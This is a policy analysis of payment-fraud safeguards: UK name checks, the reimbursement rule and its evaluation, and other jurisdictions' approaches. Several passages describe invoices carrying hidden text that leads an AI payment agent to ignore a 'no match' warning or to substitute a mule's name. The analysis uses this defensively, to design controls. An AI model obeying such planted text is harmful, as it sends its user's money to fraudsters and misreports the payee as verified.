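The closest thing to a measure of benefit is a survey in *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, published by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. In February 2026, 68% of the population had noticed the check, and half of those people, about a third of the population, said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. But the answers rely on people's own judgement and do not separate fraud from typing mistakes. None of these European figures shows how many frauds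 the check stopped.

### Three versions of the £900 invoice

A match means only that the name fits the account, not that the payer intended to pay that name or that the payee is honest. A fraudulent shop that sells walking boots and never sends them can have an account in its own name, and every check on that account will return a match.

Whether a name check catches the £900 invoice depends on where the agent gets the payee's name and account number. Suppose the genuine supplier is Alder Timber and the mule's account is in the name of Brook Collections.

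| Version | What the agent tries to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice changes only the account number | "Alder Timber" at the mule's account | No match |
| The invoice changes the name and the account number | "Brook Collections" at the mule's account | Match |
| The agent must use a stored supplier record | Alder Timber at an account that differs from the record | The payment software rejects the change before any name check |

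If only the account number changes, the mule's bank compares "Alder Timber" with "Brook Collections" and returns "no match". Latvijas Banka says the check helps to stop this kind of fraud, in which a familiar name is paired with a substituted account number. The check stops the payment only if a person or system acts on the result.

A fraudster can avoid the mismatch by changing the name as well. The hidden text might say that Brook Collections now handles Alder Timber's billing. The agent submits that name, and the bank correctly confirms that it matches the account. A person who had dealt with Alder Timber for years might hesitate at the unfamiliar name, but an agent that takes the name from the invoice has nothing to compare it with. The match may even make matters worse, because the agent can now tell the owner that the bank verified the payee.

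The hidden text could also combine the two versions by telling the agent to try "Alder Timber" first and use "Brook Collections" if the bank objects. An agent trying to finish its task might treat the second name as a correction. The danger is greater with software because it can retry a payment in seconds, without the embarrassment or suspicion a person might feel.

A stored supplier record that the agent cannot edit catches both versions, because the new account number differs from the one on file whatever name comes with it. The software could avoid stopping every genuine change of bank as well by checking the name in the stored record against the account number on the invoice. A genuine change would then pass without human help, provided the new account was in Alder Timber's name. The mule's account would return "no match" even if the invoice had changed the name, because the software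 would still submit "Alder Timber". This fails if the fraudster can open an account in the supplier's name or a very similar one, perhaps with a stolen identity as in the Hamblins' case.

### Who should act when nobody sees the warning

Confirmation of Payee was designed for a person reading the result on a screen. When an agent orders the payment, the result may reach only the agent, as one more piece of text. Someone still has to decide whether "no match" means fraud, a typing mistake or a trading name the bank does not have on file.

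The agent is the quickest to respond but a poor choice to make the final decision, because it may already have been deceived. UK Finance's *Confirmation of Payee* advises people to be wary if anyone tells them to ignore a "no match" answer. An invoice can contain hidden text telling an agent to do just that, perhaps with the excuse that the supplier's bank is updating its records. In the experiment with the $80 camera, the agent responsible for raising the alarm accepted the merchant's explanation.

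The sending firm is better placed to stop the payment. It receives the answer directly from the other bank, and its software can process that answer without reading the invoice. Banks already block some payments based on the answer. HSBC's *UK CoP outbound FAQ* tells customers that they cannot make a payment if the answer is "Account not found". According to smile's *Confirmation of Payee*, for some payments to existing payees, business customers who get a clear mismatch can only update the payee's details and start again, or cancel.

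Stopping every payment with a name mismatch would mostly stop honest payments. Pay.UK reported in *Pay.UK publishes 2025 annual report* that name checks had passed 2.7 million a day by the end of 2025, a rate of nearly a billion a year. Frontier Economics cites a count of almost half a million APP scams over Faster Payments that year. Even if a separate check had preceded every scam, only about 500 checks in a million would have involved one.

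If 14% of checks returned "no match", as in Luxembourg, the same million would include 140,000 mismatches, or 280 for every scam. This calculation mixes British and Luxembourg data, so it is only a rough guide. The ratio of mismatches to scams that the check can catch is probably much higher, because most scams involve malicious payees whose names match their accounts.

The burden on a small business may be light, though it sounds prohibitive for a bank. A business that adds 40 payees in a year would see five or six mismatches at the Luxembourg rate, and getting the supplier's exact name would resolve some of them. A phone call about each of the others is worth making to protect against a £900 loss. An insurer that pays 10,000 new claimants a year would have about 1,400 mismatches to resolve, and some claimants would wait longer for their money.

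Exempting small payments would reduce the number of interruptions, but criminals could exploit the exemption by sending small requests to many agents. It makes more sense to vary the response according to the result of the check. In Luxembourg, stopping payments for close matches as well as mismatches would raise the share of checks that lead to an interruption from 14% to 33%. A close match might therefore need only a corrected name, as long as the agent confirms the correction against the stored supplier record instead of copying whatever name the bank returns.

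An "unavailable" answer for a new payee deserves more caution. If agents could pay when a check couldn't run, fraudsters would have a reason to choose accounts that banks cannot check, just as some apparently moved to firms without the service. If these payments were stopped too, another 7% of checks in Luxembourg would lead to a stopped payment.

Once the sending firm has stopped the payment, the user should decide what happens next, because the user knows the supplier and can call a number from an old contract. The firm should ask the user directly and show the name submitted, the result of the check and any earlier account for that supplier. It should leave out the agent's explanation of the mismatch, since a fraudster may have written it. This pause also seems compatible with Article 5c, because the user can still authorize the payment.

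A British bank needs a legal basis for the pause, because under *Philipp* it has a strict duty to carry out valid orders. Since October 2024 payment firms have been able to delay payments for longer when they suspect fraud, but a mismatch alone is weak evidence of fraud because so many mismatches are innocent. It would be simpler for the user to agree, when connecting the agent, that no payment may go to a new account after a mismatch until the user confirms it. The bank would then be following its customer's instructions by waiting. If it let the agent pay without that confirmation, the user would have a strong argument that the payment fell outside the agreed consent and was unauthorized.

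This depends on the bank knowing that an agent is giving the order. An agent that logs in with its user's password and uses the ordinary banking website looks like the user to the bank. The bank will display its usual warning, and the agent can click "continue".

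## The UK rule that payment firms must refund victims

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund eligible victims of APP fraud, even when the firms did exactly what their customers ordered. A victim who clicked past a warning, or never saw one, may still get the money back. The UK Supreme Court had refused in *Philipp* to make banks protect customers from their own valid orders. Parliament and the Payment Systems Regulator imposed the refund requirement by regulation, after a voluntary code had left many victims without refunds.

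### The voluntary code

The regulator convened a group of industry and consumer representatives, which drew up the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code in May 2019. Firms that signed it promised to look for scams, warn their customers and refund victims unless an exception applied. One exception covered customers who had given too little attention to warnings.

Many of the big banks signed the code, and by 2022 it covered about 90% of relevant transactions. In 2023 the signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud, while other firms, excluding TSB, refunded 17%, according to the consultancy Frontier Economics. TSB had not signed the code but ran its own refund guarantee. Including it raises the figure for firms outside the code to 48%.

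Firms that signed the code also treated victims inconsistently. Refund rates at firms that followed the code or had a similar guarantee ranged from 49% to 85%. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service sided with the customer in 73% of complaints about APP fraud under the code in 2020/21, and in 50% the following year. Many victims therefore had to go to the ombudsman for a refund they should have had at the start. These rates can't be applied to all claims, because people who complain to an ombudsman are more likely than others to have a strong case.

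The code also left the sending firm to pay the refund, while the receiving firm, which had given the money mule an account, generally paid nothing.

### Which victims and payments qualify

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the regulator to make refunds compulsory. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) consolidates the resulting rules. They protect individuals, microenterprises and charities, but not larger companies. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million, and a charity qualifies if its annual income is below £1 million.

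The rules cover only payments sent between two UK accounts over Faster Payments or CHAPS (a same-day system mainly for large sums), where the victim does not control the receiving account. They apply to both redirected payments and payments to malicious payees, including those that a customer starts through an Open Banking provider.

The requirement does not cover card purchases, international transfers, payments for unlawful purposes or payments made before 7 October 2024. Mrs Philipp would have no claim under it even today, because her £700,000 went to the United Arab Emirates. A victim who moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and pays the fraudster from there also has no claim. The first transfer goes to the victim's own account, and the second does not use a covered payment system.

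The rule also excludes civil disputes. A buyer whose walking boots never arrive has a consumer rights problem if a genuine shop failed to deliver them, but is a victim of fraud if the shop never intended to send them. The buyer may find it hard to tell which has happened.

The regulator's guidance also covers payments that someone else makes for the victim. A payment by an accountant or lawyer can qualify for reimbursement if the client "personally authorised" it. An owner whose AI agent paid without asking would struggle to meet that condition. The reimbursement requirement does not apply if a customer gives a fraudster control of an account and the fraudster then makes the payments, but the customer may be able to claim for unauthorized payments.

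### Limits on money and time

Firms need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned a cap of £415,000, the figure in its March slides, *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 1* (2024). It announced the lower cap on 25 September 2024, less than two weeks before the rules took effect. Small firms had warned that large claims could threaten their finances. In *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024), the regulator predicted that the new cap would still allow full refunds for 99.8% of scams, representing 90% of the value. In the first year, the cap covered more than 95% of the value that qualified for a refund.

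The sending firm may also deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, to encourage customers to take care. A victim who loses £100 or less may therefore get nothing back. In its 2022 consultation, the regulator suggested a £35 excess and a separate rule that firms could ignore claims below £100. Firms replied that £35 would not make anybody more careful, and consumer groups opposed any excess. The regulator dropped the separate minimum because fraudsters might have moved to sums below it, but acknowledged that a £100 excess could have the same effect.

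A victim has 13 months from the last payment in the scam to make a claim, the same period as for an unauthorized payment. This can be too short for investment scams. Data from Refundee, a company that represents victims, suggest that people take as long as 18 months on average to report them. Someone who misses the deadline may still be able to complain to the ombudsman, normally for up to six years.

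The sending firm has five business days to decide a claim. It can pause this period while it waits for certain information, for example from the victim or the receiving firm, but must close the claim within 35 business days. The regulator first proposed 48 hours, but small banks and building societies said they could not manage that because they do not operate around the clock. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days during the first 18 months, according to data the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) published in July.

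### A £900 refund in numbers

If the owner of the microbusiness had personally read and paid the false £900 invoice, and the claim qualified, the sending firm would have to notify the receiving firm within two hours of the claim. The sending firm would refund the owner first and could then ask the receiving firm for half of the refund.

If the sending firm chooses not to deduct the excess from the victim's refund, the receiving firm may still calculate its half as though the sending firm had deducted the full £100. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications*, this does not apply when the victim is vulnerable, because the sending firm cannot then deduct an excess.

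| Treatment of the excess | Victim receives | Sending firm pays | Receiving firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending firm deducts £100 | £800 | £400 | £400 |
| Sending firm chooses to deduct nothing | £900 | £500 | £400 |
| Victim is vulnerable, so no deduction is allowed | £900 | £450 | £450 |

In the second case, the receiving firm pays half of £900, which is £450, minus half of the excess, which is £50. The sending firm therefore bears the whole cost of waiving the excess. It would save £50 by classifying the same victim as vulnerable.

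If the firms later recover some of the stolen money, they split it in the same proportions as they paid the refund. For example, if each firm paid half of an £800 refund and £200 was recovered from the mule's account, each would get £100 back. In the first year, sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. If the mule has already passed the money to a second mule, the second mule's bank owes nothing towards the refund, because the requirement applies only to the victim's own payment.

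Whether a £900 payment legally counts as authorized now matters much less to a victim who qualifies for reimbursement. The victim would normally get back between £865 and £900 if the payment was unauthorized, and between £800 and £900 under the reimbursement requirement if it was authorized. The distinction matters far more to a victim who lost over £85,000, to a company too large to qualify, and to anyone whose payment fits neither set of rules.

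### How careful a victim must be

A firm can refuse to refund a victim under the consumer standard of caution, which sets customers four duties. They must consider specific warnings from their payment firm or a national authority such as the police. They must also report a suspected scam promptly, answer the firm's reasonable questions, and either agree to a police report or make one themselves if the firm asks.

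A firm can refuse a refund to a customer for failing in one of these duties only if the failure amounts to gross negligence, which the Payment Systems Regulator describes as a "significant degree of carelessness". The firm has to prove gross negligence, and cannot use its contract to shift that burden onto the customer.

The duty to heed warnings covers only those that are directed at the particular payment and give a clear assessment of how likely it is to be a scam. A general notice about fraud would not qualify. A bare "no match" from Confirmation of Payee probably would not either, because it shows that the names differ but not how likely fraud is. The four duties also do not include phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details, though a careful business would do so.

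The old code also let a firm refuse to refund a microenterprise or charity that had ignored its own procedures for approving payments, if those procedures would have stopped the scam. The regulator said in 2023 that it would consider this point when writing guidance, but the four duties do not include it. It is also hard to say how any of the duties would apply to someone who had left the reading to an AI agent.

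Most payment firms opposed the gross negligence test. Some preferred a standard under which careless victims would lose part or all of their refund. In the 2022 consultation, 23 of the 48 responses on this question supported gross negligence, most of them from consumer groups. The Payment Systems Regulator chose the test because it wanted a higher and clearer bar that firms would apply more consistently. It also wanted to give firms more reason to prevent fraud, since a firm that can seldom blame the victim saves more money by stopping the payment.

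If a customer was vulnerable, meaning their circumstances made it harder for them to protect themselves from the scam, the firm cannot apply the standard of caution or the excess, though the £85,000 cap still applies. Bereavement, for example, might count in one case but not in another. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams PSP information sheet* adds that firms should waive the excess if it would cause financial stress to a customer with little money to fall back on.

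### What happened to fraud losses

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the policy's first year. The consultancy collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, surveyed the industry and held 25 interviews. It compared the period from April to December 2023, before the regulator had published the final rules, with the period from October 2024 to September 2025. It excluded the months in between, when firms were already preparing.

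To make the periods comparable, Frontier Economics counted only the value of scams that victims reported within six months of paying. Otherwise 2023 would have looked worse because its victims had had more time to report. In the earlier period, this method captured 80% of the value that victims eventually reported. Frontier also adjusted for the yearly summer rise in fraud.

On this measure, losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the requirement took effect. Losses per £1 million sent over Faster Payments fell more steeply, by 36%, from £181 to £116, because people were sending more money overall. The number of fraudulent payments dropped from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of smaller scams.

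Frontier could not measure how much of this was due to the reimbursement requirement, because the rules applied to every firm on the same day and left no comparable group of firms without them. Other measures took effect at about the same time. More firms joined Confirmation of Payee in October 2023 and October 2024, and a law that let banks delay suspicious payments for longer took effect three weeks after the reimbursement requirement. But the largest banks had been using Confirmation of Payee to check names since 2020, so its expansion is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

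The policy also cost payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, most of it for detecting and preventing fraud. This estimate is scaled up from the answers of 17 firms, some of which would have spent part of the money anyway. Subtracting the estimated cost from the £73 million gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

The industry's total refund costs changed little. Before the policy, firms refunded about £54 of every £100 that victims lost. Losses then fell by 21%, so the equivalent loss was £79, of which firms refunded 65%, or about £51. The change in annual refund costs varied widely between firms, from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise. At one firm, the increase was 2.6% of revenue.

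### Why UK Finance reports a rise

UK Finance reported that APP losses grew by 19% in 2025. Its figure differs from Frontier's mainly because UK Finance dates a fraud by when the payment firm closes the case, while Frontier uses the date of the payment.

If someone puts money into a fake investment fund in March 2024, discovers the fraud in August 2025 and gets the bank's decision in September, UK Finance adds the loss to its total for 2025. Frontier would assign the loss to March 2024 but leave it out of its main comparison, because the victim took more than six months to report it.

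UK Finance's figures also have a wider scope, but the two datasets showed broadly similar levels and trends when Frontier arranged its data by claim date and removed investment scams from both.

This reconciles the two sources, but it also shows that Frontier could not yet tell whether investment scams had fallen. APP losses rose again in the first half of 2026. With an average delay of 18 months, the investment cases that firms closed in that period would date from the second half of 2024, and victims would have made some of the payments after the new rules began. If losses keep rising, the delay in reporting will no longer explain the increase.

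### Refund rates of 88%, 65% and 61%

Official statements about the policy use several refund rates, which differ mainly because they divide the refunds by different totals.

| Refund rate | Source | Losses in the calculation | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator | Claims that firms accepted as reimbursable | October 2024 to March 2026 |
| 65% | Frontier Economics | All confirmed APP fraud between UK accounts over Faster Payments | January to September 2025 |
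| 61% | UK Finance | All APP fraud on personal accounts, including international payments | 2024 |

The 88% covers only claims that firms accepted. It is below 100% mainly because of the excess, the cap and individual payments that firms reject within an accepted claim. Victims made about 438,300 claims over those 18 months, and firms found about 301,500 of them reimbursable. The 88% therefore excludes nearly a third of all claims, including civil disputes and claims that firms refused because the victim had not been cautious enough.

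Frontier's 65% includes losses that the policy does not cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. The 65% and 88% rates are consistent if firms accepted claims for about £74 of every £100 lost, since 88% of £74 is roughly £65. This is only an illustration, because the periods and firms in the data differ.

The 61% comes from a year in which the requirement applied for less than three months. The regulator places it beside its own 88% but warns that the two are not directly comparable, so the difference does not show a 27-point improvement. Frontier's comparison is better because it uses the same definition before and after the requirement took effect. It shows an 11-point rise, from 54% to 65%. UK Finance's rate for personal accounts was 64% in 2025, only three points higher than in 2024.

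The Payment Systems Regulator gives an even higher figure in its response to the evaluation. It says firms now refund 97% for claims within the policy's scope, but does not show how it calculated this. The 65% figure is the more useful guide for someone who has just lost money and does not know whether their claim will qualify.

Rates at individual firms varied widely around that average, from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently and partly because they treat victims differently. Firms that had followed the old code deducted an excess in 53% of cases, compared with 93% at other firms. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others rejected none. The Payment Systems Regulator has said it will propose ways to make firms more consistent, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

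### Carelessness and false claims

Payment firms predicted in 2022 that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and tempt some to report scams that never happened. Consumer groups replied that the bank TSB had noticed no such change under its own refund guarantee.

Firms have since rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because the claimant was committing fraud. In the first quarter of 2026, about 2% of claims failed the caution test. The regulator sees no sign in these figures that people have become significantly less careful.

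However, rejection rates are a poor measure of how careful customers are. To refuse a refund under the exception, a firm must prove gross negligence, and it cannot use the exception against a vulnerable customer. Customers could become much more careless without reaching that threshold. Firms told Frontier Economics that they found the exception hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A few also suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to reject them. These firms have a financial interest in stricter rules for customers, but their accounts may still be accurate.

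Public ignorance of the policy is better evidence against the prediction. The Payment Systems Regulator (2025) published a survey of 1,448 adults in which 71% did not know the policy existed, and 49% of fraud victims had not tried to get their money back. People are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of. But this also makes the first year a weak test of what people will do once they know about it. Firms had to include the right to a refund in their customers' contracts by April 2025, and the regulator wants them to publicize it.

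### Fraud outside the rule's reach

Fraudsters can also respond by moving to payments that firms do not have to refund. Losses on international APP payments from personal accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years.

The international figures are more worrying evidence of displacement than the crypto figures, because they rose after years of little change. Crypto scams had been growing since the second quarter of 2023, before the regulator settled the final rules, and the wider popularity of cryptocurrency may explain much of their growth. Many firms also count transfers to crypto exchanges as APP fraud in the data behind Frontier's main result, so the 21% fall already partly accounts for the growth of crypto scams.

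Frontier tested how much displacement could change its verdict. It added £18 million a year to the benefits, assuming that scams not yet reported had fallen as much as the others. It then subtracted the £39 million rise in international losses, as if the policy had caused all of it.

| Item | Annual value |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in losses | £73m |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | £18m |
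| Rise in international scams | −£39m |
| Added costs to payment firms | −£44m to −£56m |
| Net benefit | −£4m to £8m |

The result is close to zero and depends on both assumptions. Without the £18 million for unreported scams, the result would be a net cost of £10 million to £22 million. If the policy caused only half of the international rise, the net benefit in the table would be about £15 million to £28 million. Frontier believes the true balance is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the policy. That is plausible, given the spread of AI tools for deceiving people, but Frontier could not quantify it. The calculation also leaves out the distress that victims avoid when a scam fails.

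### Where firms changed most

Differences between payment firms are the strongest evidence that the requirement had an effect. Its financial consequences for a firm depended on whether the firm sent or received the payment and whether it had already been refunding victims.

In a £900 fraud where the sending firm deducts the full excess, the receiving firm used to pay nothing and now pays £400. The same is true of a sending firm that had never given refunds. But a sending firm that had refunded the full £900 under the old code now pays less than half as much. If liability drives prevention, the biggest improvements should appear among receiving firms with a lot of incoming fraud and sending firms that had rarely given refunds.

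The data largely fit this prediction. Before the policy, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much of it, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest. The five firms with the highest rates then cut them by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some did not cut their rates at all. For outgoing fraud, the five firms with the highest rates cut them by 43% to 88%, while changes at the five with the lowest ranged from a 36% cut to a 64% increase. Firms outside the old code tended to have the highest rates of both incoming and outgoing fraud.

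Interviews support this explanation. At one firm that had not signed the code, the chief executive led a review of fraud controls because of the new liability. It then introduced software to hold risky payments and monitor incoming money, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast. A former signatory said that without the policy it would not have made major changes to its controls on mule accounts at that time.

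Publishing fraud data alone seems to have done much less. Since October 2023 the regulator has published figures comparing the big banks' fraud and refund rates. Firms used them to measure themselves against competitors, but Frontier found no evidence that the figures led to specific improvements or persuaded customers to switch banks.

Something other than the refund rule may explain the fall in fraud. A firm with very poor controls can improve them easily, and might have done so anyway under pressure from supervisors. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period also tend to look better in the next, because the exceptional period has ended. Cuts of more than half at all five of the worst receiving firms are large for chance alone, but the evaluation cannot separate the effects of the rule, supervision and chance.

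The evidence therefore gives moderate support to the view that payment firms prevent more fraud when they have to cover the losses. It covers one country and one year, has no comparison group, and provides little information about investment scams. It also concerns firms that could act on their new liability by delaying suspicious payments or closing mules' accounts.

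## How other jurisdictions share scam losses

Singapore, Australia, the EU and the United States have not gone as far as the UK in making payment firms refund victims of APP fraud.

Jurisdictions handle scam losses in three basic ways. A no-fault rule, like the UK's, requires that the victim be refunded whether or not any firm made a mistake. A breach-based rule makes a firm pay only if it breached a duty already set by law or a regulator. Where neither rule applies, the loss stays with the payer, who can pursue the fraudster or ask for a voluntary refund.

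Disputes under a no-fault rule are mainly about whether there was a fraud and how careless the victim was, while disputes under a breach-based rule are about the firm's conduct, and the firm holds most of the evidence. *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (Van Praag, Steennot, Kjørven and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of European law, points out that customers cannot inspect a bank's fraud monitoring. Dutch courts have let banks keep this monitoring secret because criminals could learn from the details.

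The rules also give firms different incentives. A firm that must always pay can decide for itself whether better prevention would cost less than the refunds it would avoid. A firm that pays only when it breaches its duties saves nothing on refunds by doing more than those duties require. But it knows in advance what it has to do, and does not pay for frauds it could not have detected.

### Singapore's order of payment

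Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It is a set of guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms firms. It covers only phishing scams that meet four conditions, which MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework* lists for its customers.

1. The scammer poses as a genuine business or government body.
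2. The scammer uses a text, email or other digital message to obtain the customer's login details.
3. The customer enters those details on a fake website or app.
4. The scammer uses them to take over the account and make payments.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists five duties for banks and three for telecoms firms. When a customer activates a new digital security token, the bank must block high-risk activities for 12 hours and send an immediate alert. It must also alert the customer to every outgoing payment and run a round-the-clock reporting line with a "kill switch" that lets customers freeze their accounts. If somebody is rapidly draining an account, the bank must block the payment until the bank reaches the customer, or notify the customer and hold the payment for 24 hours. MAS added this last duty after the public consultation, and banks have had to comply since June 2025.

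Telecoms firms must block text messages that display an organization's name unless they come from authorized bulk senders. They must also block texts that contain known malicious links.

Suppose a customer loses S$10,000 after following a link in a text message. The bank pays if its failure to send the required alerts caused the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms firm let through a link it should have blocked, the telecoms firm pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework. If both failed, the bank is responsible for paying first, according to Fintech News Singapore (2024). IMDA justified this order in the 2023 proposal by calling banks the custodians of customers' money and giving telecoms firms a secondary role.

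The bank leads the investigation, including into its own conduct. Straightforward cases should take up to 21 business days and complex ones up to 45, compared with five and 35 in the UK. A customer who disagrees with the outcome can go to a dispute resolution centre or to court.

The framework excludes payments that victims authorized themselves, such as those in investment and romance scams. It also excludes card payments, business accounts, malware and scams that did not use digital messages. The framework would not have covered Mr G's company, both because it was a business and because it sent the money itself.

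These exclusions leave out most scams. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the 16,821 cases reported in the first half of the year. The framework could therefore have covered at most about 3,200 cases, and probably far fewer.

In MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), its chairman explained that even sophisticated systems struggle to tell a transfer made because of deception from an ordinary one. Many of the payments that banks flag are legitimate, and the surveillance duty has already inconvenienced honest customers. This difficulty is a good reason not to blame a bank for missing a scam, but a weaker reason to leave the whole loss with the victim, who also failed to spot it.

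Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. The framework covers so few cases that it probably explains little of this fall. The police credit other measures, including the disruption of 47,500 phone lines linked to scams and orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation. Losses from phishing also fell significantly, so the framework may have helped there. But the government does not track how much scam money victims get back, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Amount of recovered and reimbursed to scam victims each year* (2026).

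Losses from business email compromise, which includes invoice scams, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million across 262 cases, an average of about S$219,000 per case. Singapore's banks and telecoms firms don't owe these victims anything under the framework.

### Australia's wider duties

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also bases liability on a firm's breach of its duties, but it covers digital platforms as well as banks and telecoms firms. It applies whether or not the scammer stole the victim's login. The framework has six principles: governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. Three of them require firms to take "reasonable steps", which sector codes will specify, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

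A "reasonable steps" standard can cover a new type of fraud without a new rule, while Singapore's regulators have to add to their list. But firms and victims may not know which steps were reasonable until someone rules on a dispute.

A firm that breaks its duties faces penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue it for damages (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026). Victims can also take a complaint about any of the three kinds of firm to a single body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. This should help someone who saw a fake advert on social media, received a text and then made a bank transfer, but doesn't know which firm was at fault.

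The government has also proposed an automatic refund for verified losses below A$3,000, without a full investigation. This would add a no-fault rule for small losses to a breach-based scheme, which makes sense if investigating three firms would cost more than the victim lost. If the scheme treats a deceived agent's user as a scam victim, the refund would also cover most frauds against AI agents with low spending limits.

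The framework has no results yet. The instrument naming the three sectors took effect on 23 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and the government published draft codes and rules for consultation five days later. Firms had to join the complaints body by 1 September 2026. Most of their other duties begin on 31 March 2027, and more should follow by the end of that year, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, Australia's financial regulator. *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the regulator was still consulting on how it would oversee the complaints body.

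Australian banks already face some liability for weak controls. HSBC Australia was fined $24.6 million in June 2026 over its customer fraud protection, and the regulator called the penalty a world first (Prickett, 2026, *Australian regulator calls $24.6 million HSBC Australia fine a world first*).

### How European courts divided

The EU's current payment services directive requires payment firms to refund most unauthorized payments but has no rule assigning losses from APP fraud. National courts and complaints bodies have disagreed about which payments count as authorized and whether a bank can be liable for an authorized payment. Van Praag and colleagues describe the position up to April 2025.

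In Norway, the complaints body treats a payment as authorized only if the customer knew they were starting a payment to somebody else. Sweden's pays less attention to what the customer understood, although it seems to make allowances for physical threats. Danish practice resembles Sweden's, but scholars and litigants have challenged it. In one Dutch case, the first body held that the customer had authorized the payments by authenticating them, but the appeal body held that they were unauthorized because the customer had never intended to transfer any money.

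Even the Norwegian test would not help the victim of an invoice scam, because the victim knows the money is going to a third party. It might help someone whose AI agent paid without their knowledge, unless the complaints body accepted the consent they gave when setting up the agent as sufficient.

The other disagreement concerns payments that the customer did authorize. The prevailing view in Belgium is that EU law rules out a claim if the bank sent the money to the account number it was given. A Brussels commercial court accepted this view in August 2024. Nine months earlier, a different chamber of the same court had applied a general duty of care and found joint liability. That decision was under appeal.

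Dutch law allows such claims in principle, but victims hardly ever win. They must show that the bank actually knew something was wrong, and the few who succeeded had reported the fraud themselves and the bank had then been slow to act. A Lisbon appeal court expected more of banks in 2024, when it criticized one whose algorithms had missed 25 transactions in 87 minutes. An AI agent could easily make legitimate payments at that rate, so speed alone would be a poor sign of fraud for agents.

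Invoice scams have been treated separately. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that neither the payer's bank nor the payee's bank is liable for processing a payment by account number without checking the payee's name. Verification of Payee rules have since made that check compulsory for many transfers.

### The EU's new Payment Services Regulation

The European Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation in 2023. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025, and Parliament's economic committee approved the final wording on 5 May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). The rules should apply about 21 months after their publication in the EU's Official Journal, according to the advisory firm Ecovis' bulletin *RegRally Insights* (2026). On that timetable, the earliest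 they could apply is February 2028, 21 months after the committee's vote.

The regulation combines all three principles. Its no-fault refund covers scams in which the fraudster pretends to work for the customer's own payment firm. The firm must refund the full amount if the customer reports the fraud to the police and the firm, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The Commission's proposal made exceptions for customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. It seems to have followed a voluntary scheme that Dutch banks adopted in 2020.

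Parliament had wanted refunds for scams that impersonated any organization, public or private. Most contributors to van Praag's article favour a rule between the two positions. They would refund victims whenever a fraudster exploits trust in the payment system by persuading them to act to protect their money. The rule would cover the scam against Mrs Philipp, in which a man told her that he worked for a financial regulator. It would exclude romance scams, which in their view exploit trust in social media and the people one meets there.

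Singapore's regulators also cited confidence in digital banking, but to justify covering only unauthorized payments. The goal of preserving confidence therefore does not by itself determine which payments a refund rule should cover. A customer who loses their savings to someone posing as a bank employee may lose faith in the bank whether they revealed a password or made the transfer themselves.

For other scams, the regulation makes payment firms liable for failures in their own controls. According to the law firm Linklaters, they must check the payee's name against the account number for all credit transfers and cover losses from fraud if that check fails. Both the payer's and the payee's firms must monitor transactions, according to PwC Legal (2026), and the payee's firm must freeze any payment it finds suspicious. Firms must also let customers set spending limits. The payer generally bears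 the loss if the controls worked and the fraudster did not pose as the payer's payment firm.

According to Parliament's summary, the regulation also treats a payment as unauthorized if a fraudster "initiates or changes" it. In an ordinary invoice scam, the fraudster changes the invoice before the victim starts the payment. With an AI agent, hidden text might cause the agent to replace the account number after the user has approved a particular payment. The user could then argue that the fraudster had changed the payment, but this argument is weaker if the agent took the false number from the invoice at the start.

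Under these rules, an online platform may have to compensate a payment firm that has refunded a scam victim, but only if someone told the platform about the fraudulent content and it failed to remove it. The platform does not owe the victim a refund. If it acts promptly on reports, it owes nothing, even if its adverts had already deceived many people. Large platforms and search engines must also limit financial services adverts to those from authorized firms, according to the trade publication Finextra.

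### Zelle and American practice

In the United States, the payer usually bears the loss from an authorized payment. The best-known example is Zelle, a network for fast transfers between bank accounts that seven large banks own through Early Warning Services. Regulation E generally does not help a consumer who was deceived into sending the money.

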